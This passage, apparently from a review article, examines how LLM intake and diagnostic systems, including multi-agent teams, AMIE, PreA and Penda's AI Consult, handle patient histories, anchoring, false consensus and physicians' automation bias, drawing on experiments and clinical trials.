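Accuracy fell by 7 to 39 percentage points, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than random guessing. The patient's belief matched 81% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's errors and 47% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's. Zuo and colleagues compare these figures with too low a benchmark, the one-third expected by chance. They had chosen the most tempting wrong answer as the patient's belief, and it would probably have attracted more than a third of the errors anyway. The fall in accuracy is better evidence that the patient influenced the models.

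Prompts helped only a little. Telling the models to consider all relevant medical aspects raised accuracy for all six, by 2.5 to 5.5 points. Warning them to watch for the patient's bias changed accuracy by −2.5 to +7.8 points. Telling them to separate objective facts from opinions step by step made four of the six less accurate.

The last column shows the scores when a different model, o1-mini, read the finished conversation and chose the answer. OpenAI designed o1-mini to reason at length before answering. Zuo and colleagues calculate that using o1-mini recovered about 90% or more of the lost accuracy for every interviewer except GPT-4o. But o1-mini is also better at answering exam questions, so it raised scores with neutral patients too. The harm that insistent patients still did is therefore the difference between o1-mini's own scores with neutral and insistent patients. That difference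 was 14.8 points when it read GPT-3.5 Turbo's conversations (78.5% with neutral patients and 63.7% with insistent ones) and between 5.5 and 12.5 points with the other interviewers.

When o1-mini also conducted the interview, its accuracy fell by only 2.1 points, from 87.2% to 85.1%. The most likely explanation is that the other interviewers had followed the patient's lead, and o1-mini couldn't fully make up for that afterwards. Bringing in a stronger model at the end is therefore a poor substitute for a good interviewer. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) found that models' reasoning modes also generally failed to improve accuracy reliably when facts arrived over several turns.

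Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that the insistent patient is an extreme case. Real patients usually hold their theories less firmly, and they are sometimes right. No patient in the experiment held a correct theory, so a model that ignored patients' opinions would have done well.

### Biases written into the instructions

In *AgentClinic* (2026), Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues had a doctor agent question a patient agent and request tests, with up to 20 exchanges per case. They then added cognitive biases to one agent's instructions. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 52% to 50.3% when the doctor was biased and to 48% when the patient was. The accuracy of Mixtral-8x7B, a weaker model, fell from 37% to 29% with a biased doctor and to 35% with a biased patient. These figures are averages over several biases, so they don't isolate the effect of anchoring.

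In tests of gender bias, GPT-4 openly refused the bias instruction in 25 of 215 conversations, so its small losses don't show that it resists bias. Mixtral may have had larger losses partly because it followed the bias instructions more readily. Even without a bias instruction, GPT-4 obtained only 67% of the relevant facts in a sample of cases (72% when its diagnosis was right and 63% when it was wrong).

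Hassan, Liu and colleagues, in *Modeling Cognitive and Implicit Biases in Multi-Agent Medical Systems for Clinical Diagnoses* (2025), added a specialist agent that the doctor agent could consult after seeing the patient. All the agents ran on GPT-4.1. The researchers gave the bias instruction mainly to the doctor agent and tested 33 biases on exam cases and cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Some were cognitive biases, and others were prejudices about characteristics such as race or weight. The table shows some of the results.

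| Bias in the doctor agent's instructions | Accuracy on exam cases | Accuracy on journal cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 52% |
| Anchoring | 76% | 44% |
| Confirmation bias | 68% | 48% |
| Premature closure | 48% | 44% |
| Following the majority | 68% | 24% |
| Prejudice about race | 56% | 40% |
| Prejudice about weight | 76% | 28% |

Each figure comes from 25 cases, so one case changes it by four percentage points. Anchoring led to one fewer correct diagnosis on the exam cases and two fewer on the journal cases, differences too small to distinguish from chance. The paper's discussion reports that anchoring reduced accuracy on exam cases by 18%, but its own table shows a fall of four points. Premature closure led to eight fewer correct diagnoses on the exam cases, which is a substantial drop, but an agent that follows an instruction to stop early will naturally do worse. The specialist's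 presence didn't prevent this drop, though it may have reduced it.

All 33 biases lowered accuracy on both sets of cases, but each set has only one baseline run. If that run scored high by chance, every bias would look harmful.

Liu, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions*, inserted hints into the doctor agent's conversation without changing its instructions. The team of agents again ran on GPT-4.1 and included a specialist. Another agent, standing in for a human adviser, knew the correct diagnosis and gave hints that suggested a right or wrong branch of medicine and type of disease. The researchers inserted them at points where the doctor agent's working diagnosis had changed sharply from one turn to the next. Many of these points came in the second or third turn with the patient, or when the specialist joined.

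In the main test, the team got 50% of cases right without hints. A correct hint raised this to 56%, or 60% if it came with reasons, and a wrong hint lowered it to 48%. When the researchers phrased wrong hints in the style of nine cognitive biases, accuracy in 50 cases ranged from 44% to 52%, and anchoring hints left it at 50%.

A smaller test suggests that accuracy can fall much further. In 25 cases, a wrong hint during the patient interview cut accuracy from 60% to 32% (from 15 correct diagnoses to eight), and a wrong hint during the specialist consultation cut it to 40%. The paper's abstract leaves this result out and gives the largest loss as 6%. The size of the effect is uncertain with so few cases, but the result is a reason to worry about wrong suggestions during the history.

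Correct hints also had a drawback, because the doctor agent more often finished early after receiving one, sometimes without consulting the specialist. Liu and colleagues could supply correct hints because they knew the answers, but a physician who interrupts a real system doesn't know whether their hint is right.

### How agents come to share a mistake

Suppose three agents discuss the woman with stomach pain. All run on the same model and read the same transcript, in which she mentions both heartburn and dark urine. The first agent argues confidently for reflux. The second would probably have favored reflux anyway, given the shared model and transcript, and it has now also read the first agent's argument. The third points out that reflux doesn't explain dark urine and suggests gallstones. A fourth agent then summarizes the discussion as "The team considers reflux most likely." If the agents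 work from that summary in another round, they will no longer see any mention of dark urine.

Agreement between agents can also mislead whoever reads the result. Suppose an agent is three times as likely to favour reflux when a patient has it as when she doesn't. If the odds of reflux start out even, one such opinion raises its probability from 50% to 75%. Three such agents that agree independently would multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, which gives 96%. But if the second and third agents would repeat the first one's opinion whatever disease the patient had, their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability should stay at 75% however many agents repeat it.

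In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) looked for such problems in the discussions themselves. Their audit, MedAgentAudit, covers 14,400 runs of six multi-agent systems on medical questions, some with images. They first read a sample of discussions and identified ten kinds of failure, then had a language model check for each kind as the agents worked.

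| Stage | Failure | Share of audited cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the case | Stating a finding that isn't there | 16.6% |
| Reading the case | Ignoring or misreading the required source, such as an image | 4.6% |
| Discussion | Choosing specialists who don't fit the case | 22.7% |
| Discussion | Giving generic opinions without specialist reasoning | 42.7% |
| Discussion | Repeating first views without rechecking the evidence | 98.4% |
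| Discussion | Leaving a conflict unresolved | 9.3% |
| Final decision | Accepting a view because of the agent's role | 28.8% |
| Final decision | Changing position between rounds | 18.5% |
| Final decision | Overlooking contradictory reasoning | 5.5% |
| Final decision | Letting a wrong majority override a correct minority | 5.1% |

Some rates cover only the systems or cases in which the failure could occur. They are also approximate, since medical experts rejected 48 of the 200 failures they reviewed from those the auditing model had reported. The 98.4% figure is not as bad as it looks, because an agent that was right the first time would be right to repeat its answer.

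In one case, an agent chose the right answer to a question about a tissue specimen but mistook the specimen's label for a surgical clamp. Other agents built on this mistake, and eventually the whole team agreed on a wrong answer. In another case, two specialists kept to the same answer about a pelvic scan, but the final agent followed the agent labelled "Radiology" instead.

The rate at which a wrong majority overrode a correct minority rose from about 4% in the first round to 17–19% in later rounds. This doesn't prove that further discussion is harmful, because systems that stop once the agents agree carry only disputed cases into later rounds. The overall rate of 5.1% probably understates how often a correct minority is overridden, since it counts all audited cases, including those with no correct minority.

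The agents in the audit had the case material from the start, so they didn't take a history. The audit also didn't plant misleading clues, so it shows how errors survive in a team but not how often a team anchors.

### Keeping the agents' mistakes independent

Using different models is one way to keep agents from making the same mistakes. In *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?* (2026), Yuan, Zhang and colleagues gave three doctor agents the same instructions and had them speak in a fixed order. Each read the whole conversation and proposed a ranked list of diagnoses, and a supervisor running on o4-mini produced the final list. Some teams ran all three doctors on one model, while the mixed team used o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, one for each doctor.

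| System (best result of its kind in each column) | Right first choice, rare diseases | Right diagnosis in top ten, rare diseases | Right first choice, case reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 37.6% | 56.4% | 32.1% |
| Three doctors on one model | 36.6% | 57.1% | 35.8% |
| Three doctors on different models | 39.3% | 61.4% | 36.4% |

The mixed team did best in every column, but its first choices were only slightly better. Its first choice was right in 60 of the 165 case reports, compared with 59 for the best one-model team. Its clearest advantage was that it more often included the right diagnosis somewhere on its list. Discussion among copies of the same model can make the list worse. Three copies of Gemini listed the right diagnosis for 51.9% of rare-disease cases, compared with 56.4% for Gemini alone.

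The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing models, because the Gemini and Claude teams also had an o4-mini supervisor. On the case reports, Gemini and Claude each got about 20% right alone and about 33% in teams, which is close to what o4-mini achieved alone, so much of the gain could have come from the supervisor. The mixed team also missed some diagnoses that other systems caught. In 7% to 14% of cases in the larger sets, the system it was compared with listed the right diagnosis and the mixed team didn't.

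Another defence is to have the agents answer before they read one another's opinions. Aegle does this, but its developers measured the effect only on the quality of the notes. Microsoft's researchers found that combining several separate panels improved accuracy, which is better evidence that independence helps. But the results with o1-mini suggest that separate readers can't fully make up for a one-sided interview.

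The evidence for assigning one agent to disagree is weaker, because Ke and colleagues tested their devil's advocate agent only on cases where the first diagnosis was wrong.

Researchers have measured accuracy with all three of these defences in place, but they haven't shown that any of them reduces anchoring. Zuo and colleagues' method could be adapted to test this. Each team would interview the same patients twice, once with the patients neutral and once with them insistent. A smaller fall in accuracy when the patients were insistent would indicate a better defence.

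Finally, a system can keep minority diagnoses visible. Zhu and colleagues recommend showing the physician how the agents voted, why some disagreed and which contradictions remain, but they didn't test whether this helps. In Yuan and colleagues' study, the mixed team's list contained the right diagnosis, but not in first place, for about 22% of the rare-disease cases. Showing only the top answer would have hidden it. But a physician wouldn't always recognise the right diagnosis among nine others, and would soon stop reading lists of ten for common complaints such as stomach ache. One line may be enough: "Two agents favour reflux; one favours gallstones because antacids failed and the urine was dark."

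## What AI history-taking has achieved with real patients

The main clinical studies of AI at intake have tested single systems, not teams of agents like Aegle. In Boston and in China, a chatbot took a history before the visit. In Kenya, clinicians took the history and a language model checked their notes while the patient was still there. Because these studies tested single systems, they can't show whether several agents would do better than one, but they can show whether patients will answer a machine's questions and whether clinicians find the answers useful, which matters for any intake system.

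### A chatbot before the visit in Boston

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a single agent that moves through five phases, from asking about the main complaint to answering the patient's last questions. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center between April and November 2025. The team released the results in March 2026, and *The Lancet* published the study in October.

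The patients had booked urgent appointments, each for a single problem. Up to five days beforehand, they typed answers to AMIE's questions on their own computers. AMIE kept a running summary, a list of possible diagnoses and a list of missing facts, and used them to choose its next question. It then summarized its understanding for the patient, invited corrections, and suggested diagnoses to discuss at the appointment. The clinician received the transcript, a summary and the suggested diagnoses.

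A physician watched each chat live through screen sharing and had to stop it if the patient might harm someone, became very distressed, asked to stop, or seemed at risk of clinical harm from the conversation. None of the 100 completed chats had to be stopped, which is reassuring, but if 3% of chats called for a stop, 100 chats would still pass without one about one time in 20. Clinic staff had also screened out emergencies beforehand, so the study couldn't test whether AMIE recognises them.

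The March version describes three occasions when a supervising physician stepped in. One physician asked about further symptoms to rule out an emergency, one explained when to seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE for placing a patient's past surgery in the future. The *Lancet* version reports one invented statement and five chats in which clinicians added information, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) gives the total as up to six chats. Without a physician watching, some of those patients might have waited days for the missing advice.

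Of the 114 patients who started a chat, 100 finished it and 98 of those attended their appointment. Most of the others had technical trouble, but two had to leave because they raised a pregnancy or a mental health problem, which the study excluded. Both wanted to discuss something other than the reason recorded for their appointment. A chat before the visit can therefore reveal that a recorded reason like "heartburn?" is misleading, though these two patients might well have told the clinician anyway.

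### How often AMIE listed the right diagnosis

Eight weeks after each visit, three internists who hadn't seen AMIE's suggestions read the patient's records and decided on a final diagnosis. AMIE had ranked it first for 55 of the 98 patients (56%), in its top three for 73 (about 75%) and in its top seven for 88 (90%). Very close matches also counted.

These scores may be too high, because AMIE could have influenced the diagnoses it was scored against. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it depended largely on the judgement of clinicians, who had been sent AMIE's list. If a clinician saw "reflux" on the list and then diagnosed reflux, AMIE would get credit whether or not the patient had it. AMIE did score somewhat higher for these 52 patients than for the 46 whose diagnosis a test had confirmed. But the difference wasn't statistically significant, and diagnoses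 that need no test may be easier.

Physicians also compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with the clinicians', without being told which were which. They rated the diagnoses about equally good and the plans about equally safe and appropriate, but found the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. In an earlier study with 159 simulated cases, AMIE diagnosed more accurately than primary care physicians, but those physicians could only communicate with patients by typing. The clinicians in the real clinic could examine the patient and look up past records, and many had read AMIE's transcript. The clinic comparison therefore doesn't show how well they would have done without AMIE.

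### What patients and clinicians thought of AMIE

Clinicians returned questionnaires for 60 of the visits, but hadn't had a chance to read AMIE's material in 16 of them. For the other 44 visits, they found the material helpful for preparing in 33 and thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did in 25. They rated one chat "somewhat harmful" because, Hits Radio reports, a possible cancer on the list had made the patient anxious.

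Brodeur and colleagues also interviewed the ten clinicians with the most patients in the study. They said they could spend less of the visit gathering facts and more of it checking them, and they compared AMIE's summaries to the work of a third-year medical student. Patients said the chat had helped them organize their thoughts. Their attitudes to AI improved after the chat and were still better after the appointment, but fewer than half were confident that the system would keep their information confidential or that it was honest and trustworthy.

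Schaekermann (2026) announced the publication on Google's website under the headline *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. The interviews support that headline only weakly. The study had no comparison group, so nobody knows how the same visits would have gone if patients had spent the time writing down their symptoms on paper. The participants were also volunteers who received $25 to $50 for the chat and knew that a physician was watching.

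All the visits took place at one academic practice, where every participant was already a patient. Results could differ at a clinic that has never seen the patient, or one without a physician to supervise each chat. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the study, and many of the researchers work for Google. One of the two physicians who scored AMIE's accuracy was a visiting researcher at Google for part of the study. The funding is a good reason for someone else to repeat the study. The researchers wrote that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management".

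### A randomized trial before specialist visits

A trial in China, reported by Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, did have a comparison group. Patients at two hospitals were randomly assigned to use a chatbot called PreA on their own, use it with help from staff, or go straight to the specialist. PreA is also a single system, running on a small OpenAI model. It takes a history and gives the specialist a report with suggested diagnoses and tests. The analysis covered 2,069 patients and 111 specialists in 24 fields.

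| Average | PreA alone | No PreA |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's time with the chatbot | 3.51 minutes | – |
| Specialist's time reading the report | 0.25 minutes | 0.07 minutes |
| Consultation | 3.14 minutes | 4.41 minutes |
| Ease of communication, rated by patients (out of 5) | 3.99 | 3.44 |
| Value of the report for coordinating care, rated by specialists (out of 5) | 3.69 | 1.73 |

Including reading time, averaged across both groups that used PreA, the chatbot saved the specialist about 65 seconds per patient. But patients spent a total of 6.65 minutes describing their problem to the chatbot and the specialist, compared with 4.41 minutes to the specialist alone. Staff help made no significant difference to any of the main results.

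The specialists' ratings are less impressive than they look, because the report for patients without PreA contained only their age and sex, and almost any history would have been more useful. A paper questionnaire would have been a fairer comparison. Patients also knew whether they had used the chatbot, which could have affected their own ratings.

Tao and colleagues compared PreA's reports with the specialists' notes, but didn't count how many relevant facts each history contained. The two histories largely agreed in 65.8% of cases and disagreed in fewer than 6%. In the rest, the specialist had left the history section of the note blank. Experts rated PreA's reports higher than the notes, although a completed report will easily score higher than a blank section. The comparison suggests that a chatbot could preserve facts that a specialist with four minutes per patient never writes down.

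Two smaller studies looked more directly at the content of the history. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) describes a study in which the chatbot Spine-GPT produced more complete histories than usual, judged against 18 items. The researchers didn't assign patients at random, and the patients were at a specialist clinic, so someone had already narrowed down the problem. In the other study, 31 patients or caregivers in a children's emergency department gave a history to ChatGPT while they waited. Physicians liked the summaries but noticed missing details about earlier visits.

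### Checking the history during the visit in Kenya

Software can also check a history that a clinician has taken. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult that does this with a single OpenAI model, GPT-4o. Most of the network's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Whenever an officer finishes filling in certain fields of the record, such as the main complaint, the clinical notes or the diagnosis, the model reviews everything entered so far. It returns a green light for no concerns, a yellow light for advice the officer may open, or a red light for advice the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

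The developers first tried running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then, officers had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. The tool works better if the warning comes earlier. Similarly, GPs in the experiments by Kostopoulou and colleagues benefited from seeing a list of diagnoses before asking any questions.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 20,589 visits to officers who had the tool with 18,990 visits to officers who didn't. The researchers randomly chose which officers at each of 15 clinics got the tool. Then 108 physicians, who didn't know an AI was involved, rated the records of 5,666 visits. The table covers the main study period. Its last two columns are approximate rates calculated from the reductions the researchers report.

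| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | Visits with an error, no AI | Visits with an error, AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 28% | 19% |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | 57% | 49% |

The history improved the most, with about one fewer error for every 11 visits. After adjustment for differences between officers, clinics and patients, errors fell by 25%. But the physicians saw only the written record, so they couldn't tell whether officers had asked more questions or just recorded more of the answers. By the end of the study, notes were typically about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Visits were also longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes instead of 13.0, which is consistent with either explanation.

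The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error. When two rated the same history, their agreement was only modestly better than chance (0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Such random disagreement would tend to hide a real benefit, not make a false one appear. When language models rated the same kinds of records, the measured reduction in history errors was larger (46%), possibly because officers had learned to write notes that language models rate highly.

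The tool reduced errors in the history, diagnosis and treatment more once Penda encouraged officers to use it. In the first month, officers with the tool made 17% fewer errors in the history and 14% fewer in choosing tests, but the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were too small to distinguish from chance. During that month, they left red warnings unresolved almost as often as officers who couldn't see the warnings. Penda then appointed colleagues as coaches and showed officers how they compared with their peers, and the share of visits with an unresolved red warning fell from 35–40% to 20%. The developers had also relaxed the tool's rules for the history, because the first version raised red warnings for more missing details than officers could realistically collect.

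Better records did not clearly lead to better health. About a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda reached fewer than 40% of patients to ask this question. OpenAI paid for the study and helped analyse it.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a later trial at 16 Penda clinics, designed to measure patient outcomes. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and again assigned the tool to clinical officers at random. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower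 to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than to the other.

Treatment seldom fails in this setting, so even a useful tool has little room to improve the result. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool's effect was between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. But reviewers of 2,000 visits were more likely to find the note comprehensive (odds ratio 1.68) and the diagnosis appropriate (1.74) when officers had the tool. They also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts, and judged about 92% safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and partly in another 57.3%.

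### What patients leave out

A chatbot could help patients mention concerns they would not raise in a short visit, because it is not rushed and can ask every time whether there is "something else" they want to discuss. Sorin and Klang cite interviews with patients and primary care physicians that identified lack of time, differing priorities and embarrassment as obstacles to raising a concern. They also describe an experiment with 20 family physicians in which asking the "something else" question left fewer concerns unaddressed and didn't lengthen the visit.

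Patients may be more or less open with a machine than with a physician. Brodeur and colleagues cite interviews in which some patients trusted a chatbot partly because it didn't judge them. But patients who doubt that a system will keep their answers private may not mention alcohol, sex or violence at home. The Boston study can't settle this because its patients knew a physician was reading along.

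Patients who are willing to talk may still leave out important facts if they don't know which ones matter. In a randomized study of 1,298 members of the public, which Sorin and Klang also describe, help from a language model didn't improve people's decisions about what to do in fictional medical situations. Some participants left out relevant information, and the models sometimes misinterpreted what they said. The woman with stomach pain would still mention her dark urine only if asked.

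A chatbot can also lose facts or change their meaning when it writes its summary. Sorin and Klang give the example of a patient who says "I think this is anxiety" and a summary that reads "Symptoms caused by anxiety." The patient's guess could then reach the physician as a finding. Patients can catch some of these mistakes if the system shows them the summary, as AMIE does, but they may not notice what is missing.

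### Patients who can't use the chatbot

The Boston study enrolled only adults who had English as their main language, an account on the clinic's website, and a laptop or desktop computer. About half the participants were under 50, but more than half of the clinic's urgent visits were by people over 60. Supervisors noticed that older patients often needed longer, because they typed slowly and had more illnesses and medicines to describe. Their histories are also the hardest to fit into a short appointment.

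PreA reached a wider group. It accepted speech as well as typing, and a relative or other carer took part on the patient's behalf in 22% of cases. About 15% of participants had no more than a primary school education. Consultations became shorter at every level of education and income, so a chatbot need not exclude people with little schooling.

Language is harder to deal with because a translated history can contain errors that neither the patient nor the physician notices. According to Sorin and Klang, a smaller share of interpreting errors in children's emergency visits could have affected care when a professional interpreted than when a relative did or there was no interpreter. They recommend that patients be able to check the summary in their own language and use a trained interpreter.

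### What an examination adds

Brodeur and colleagues suggest that AMIE's lists of diagnoses were longer, and its plans less practical, partly because it could not examine patients or read their records. A chatbot can ask the woman about the colour of her urine, but it cannot press under her right ribs while she breathes in. A clinician might also notice that her eyes are slightly yellow, which she may not have seen herself.

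Software can still affect what the clinician examines. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Nairobi clinical officer who listened to a baby's heart and heard a whoosh, a possible sign of a heart defect. She said she would have missed it on any other day, and credited AI Consult with helping. A specialist confirmed the defect. One story can't show how often this happens, but it illustrates an advantage of checking the record during the visit, while the clinician can still examine the patient if something is missing.

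However, the tool can use only what the clinician enters. Penda reviewed 12 safety reports from the first study and found three in which AI Consult could not have changed the outcome, because the record lacked the necessary facts or the patient left too early. If an officer types only "burning stomach pain", the model may suggest asking about the urine, but it can't account for dark urine that the officer hasn't recorded.

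### What carries over to a team of agents

| Study | System | Main evidence about the history | Main evidence about patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brodeur and colleagues | One agent asks | Physicians' ratings of the chats | Safety during the chat, patients' opinions |
| Tao and colleagues | One chatbot asks | Comparison with specialists' notes | Patients' opinions, waiting time |
| Korom and colleagues | One model checks | Errors in the written record | Feeling better after about a week |
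| Agweyu and colleagues | One model checks | Completeness of the note | Treatment failure within 14 days |

Results that depend on the patient's side of the conversation probably also apply to a multi-agent system, because the patient would see the same chat window. People who can't type or don't trust the software will have the same difficulty however many agents it uses. The accuracy figures don't apply, because adding agents improved diagnosis in some simulated tests and made it worse in others, and these clinical studies give no reason to expect either result.

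Halfway through the Boston study, AMIE became so slow that the researchers switched to a faster version of its model. Penda had to rework AI Consult to answer in under three seconds on average, because late advice was useless to the officers. Delays could be a bigger problem for a team such as MeDxAgent, which makes many model calls per turn, though some can run at the same time and newer models may be quicker.

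### Why none of these studies measured anchoring

None of the four studies planted a misleading first clue or varied the order of the facts, so none directly tested whether the AI or the clinician anchored. Two of them include analyses that come close to testing this.

Brodeur and colleagues looked at AMIE's list of diagnoses after each turn. In conversations that ended with the right diagnosis, the list was already much more accurate after the first turn than in the others, and it kept improving. In the others, further questions didn't improve the list. AMIE's confidence rose in both groups. The researchers compare this to premature closure in physicians, but hard cases could produce the same pattern without any bias, since a rare disease is likely to be missing from both the first list and the last.

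Tao and colleagues checked whether specialists were copying PreA's conclusions. They trained a program to tell the notes of patients who had used PreA from the notes of those who hadn't, and it did little better than guessing. They take this as compelling evidence that specialists didn't adopt the chatbot's content directly. But PreA suggested different diagnoses to different patients, and most of its suggestions were probably reasonable. If specialists had made a mistake by following it in one case out of 30, the notes as a whole would look much the same. And if the notes didn't change, PreA didn't measurably improve the history that specialists recorded, even though it had given them a fuller one.

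Researchers could test the AI for anchoring in a real clinic without deceiving anyone. Clinics already record a reason for each appointment, and it is sometimes wrong, as it was for the two patients who had to leave the Boston study. Researchers could show a chatbot that entry before a random half of its conversations. If the chatbot missed more diagnoses and asked fewer questions about the alternatives after seeing a wrong entry, that would be good evidence of anchoring. Running the same trial with a team of agents would show whether a wrong entry affects the team less than it affects a single model.

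## When the AI's summary becomes the physician's starting point

Suppose the woman with stomach pain answers a chatbot's questions the evening before her visit, and her physician then opens a summary that begins "Probable reflux." Like "heartburn?", this can anchor the physician, and it may be harder to doubt because it seems to be based on a full history. But if the summary also mentions gallstones, it could prompt the physician to consider them when they would otherwise have come to mind too late.

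A summary that contains a diagnosis also makes it easy to count the same evidence twice. Suppose reflux and gallstones start out equally likely, and burning pain has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of reflux. The software suggests reflux because the patient typed that her pain burns. The physician reads the suggestion, and then the patient describes the same burning pain in person. The odds of reflux should now be 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. A physician who treats the software's suggestion as separate evidence of the same strength will count the burning pain twice and arrive at 4 to 1, or 80%.

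Ly and colleagues had to infer from hospital records how a triage note about heart failure affected physicians. Researchers who study AI advice can measure its effect more directly, because they can write the advice themselves and choose at random who sees it.

### Physicians who receive wrong advice

Automation bias means following a machine's output when one's own evidence or judgement should have overruled it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, which did not exist. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists,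 the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

Training in AI use doesn't seem to prevent the problem. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the scores cover all six cases and the errors lowered scores only in the three cases where they appeared, the loss in those three was about 28 points.

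Qazi and colleagues attribute the difference to automation bias, but their comparison mixes the harm from wrong advice with the benefit of correct advice. The control group saw correct advice, which presumably raised its scores. A physician who rejected the wrong advice and did as well as they would have alone could still have scored lower than the control group. A third group without AI would have shown how much each effect contributed.

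*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested physicians with and without AI help. Thirteen Spanish family physicians each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose conditions were hard to diagnose. In 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random, a system built on OpenAI's GPT-4o models listened, showed the physician a changing list of possible diagnoses, and suggested questions to ask. In the other 120, the system still produced diagnoses, but the physician couldn't see them.

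When the system's leading suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis first in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). Physicians who couldn't see it did so in 19 of 47 (40%), evidently because the same features of a case often misled both the physician and the software. Only the difference of about 17 points could be due to seeing the suggestion, and with so few consultations, even that could be chance.

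Experiments with planted errors also can't show how often AI advice does harm in practice. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which no errors were planted, and the software was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings (2.3%). After seeing the software's output, pathologists became less accurate in 32 readings and corrected a wrong diagnosis in 477.

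An intake system is likely to be wrong more often than that. AMIE, for example, ranked the final diagnosis first for only 56% of patients in Boston. A pathologist who doubts the software can also look at the tissue again, but a physician reading an intake summary can't see what the chatbot didn't ask.

### What the physician could see

An intake system can hand over its work in several forms, some of which contain more of a conclusion than others.

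| What the physician receives | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | Keeps the patient's own words and shows what the AI asked | Takes longest to read |
| Facts sorted under headings | Quick to read and contains no diagnosis | The AI may have dropped or reworded a fact |
| Unranked list of diagnoses | Suggests diseases to ask about | Doesn't show which are likely |
| Ranked diagnoses | Shows which diseases the AI rates most probable | The first entry can act like "heartburn?" |
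| Disagreement among agents | Shows which findings don't fit the leading diagnosis | May look like several independent opinions |

Few physicians would read a whole transcript. In the Chinese trial of PreA, specialists spent about 15 seconds on the chatbot's report. A sensible compromise would be to show the sorted facts and link each one to what the patient typed, so that a physician who wonders about "urine dark twice" can check the original wording.

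One experiment gives reason to doubt that a ranked list of diagnoses is safer than a single diagnosis, even though the list contains alternatives. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases from a short description and a scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

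| Form of advice | Change in accuracy compared with no AI | How often radiologists followed a wrong first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | +5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | +2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically reliable. The ranges depend on whether the explanation given with the wrong diagnosis was correct.

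The comparison isn't entirely fair to the list, because GPT-4 produced each form separately and made different mistakes in each. Its first choice was wrong in seven of the 20 cases with the list, five with the single diagnosis and four with the reasoning, so the list may simply have contained more tempting errors. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which all three forms were right or all three were wrong, they no longer found a significant benefit from the reasoning.

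Other researchers have found that explaining an AI's answer does little to protect clinicians from its errors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians' answers often stayed the same or got worse after they saw a biased response from a language model, and showing them the model's reasoning didn't reduce the effect. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an earlier randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations didn't eliminate the harm.

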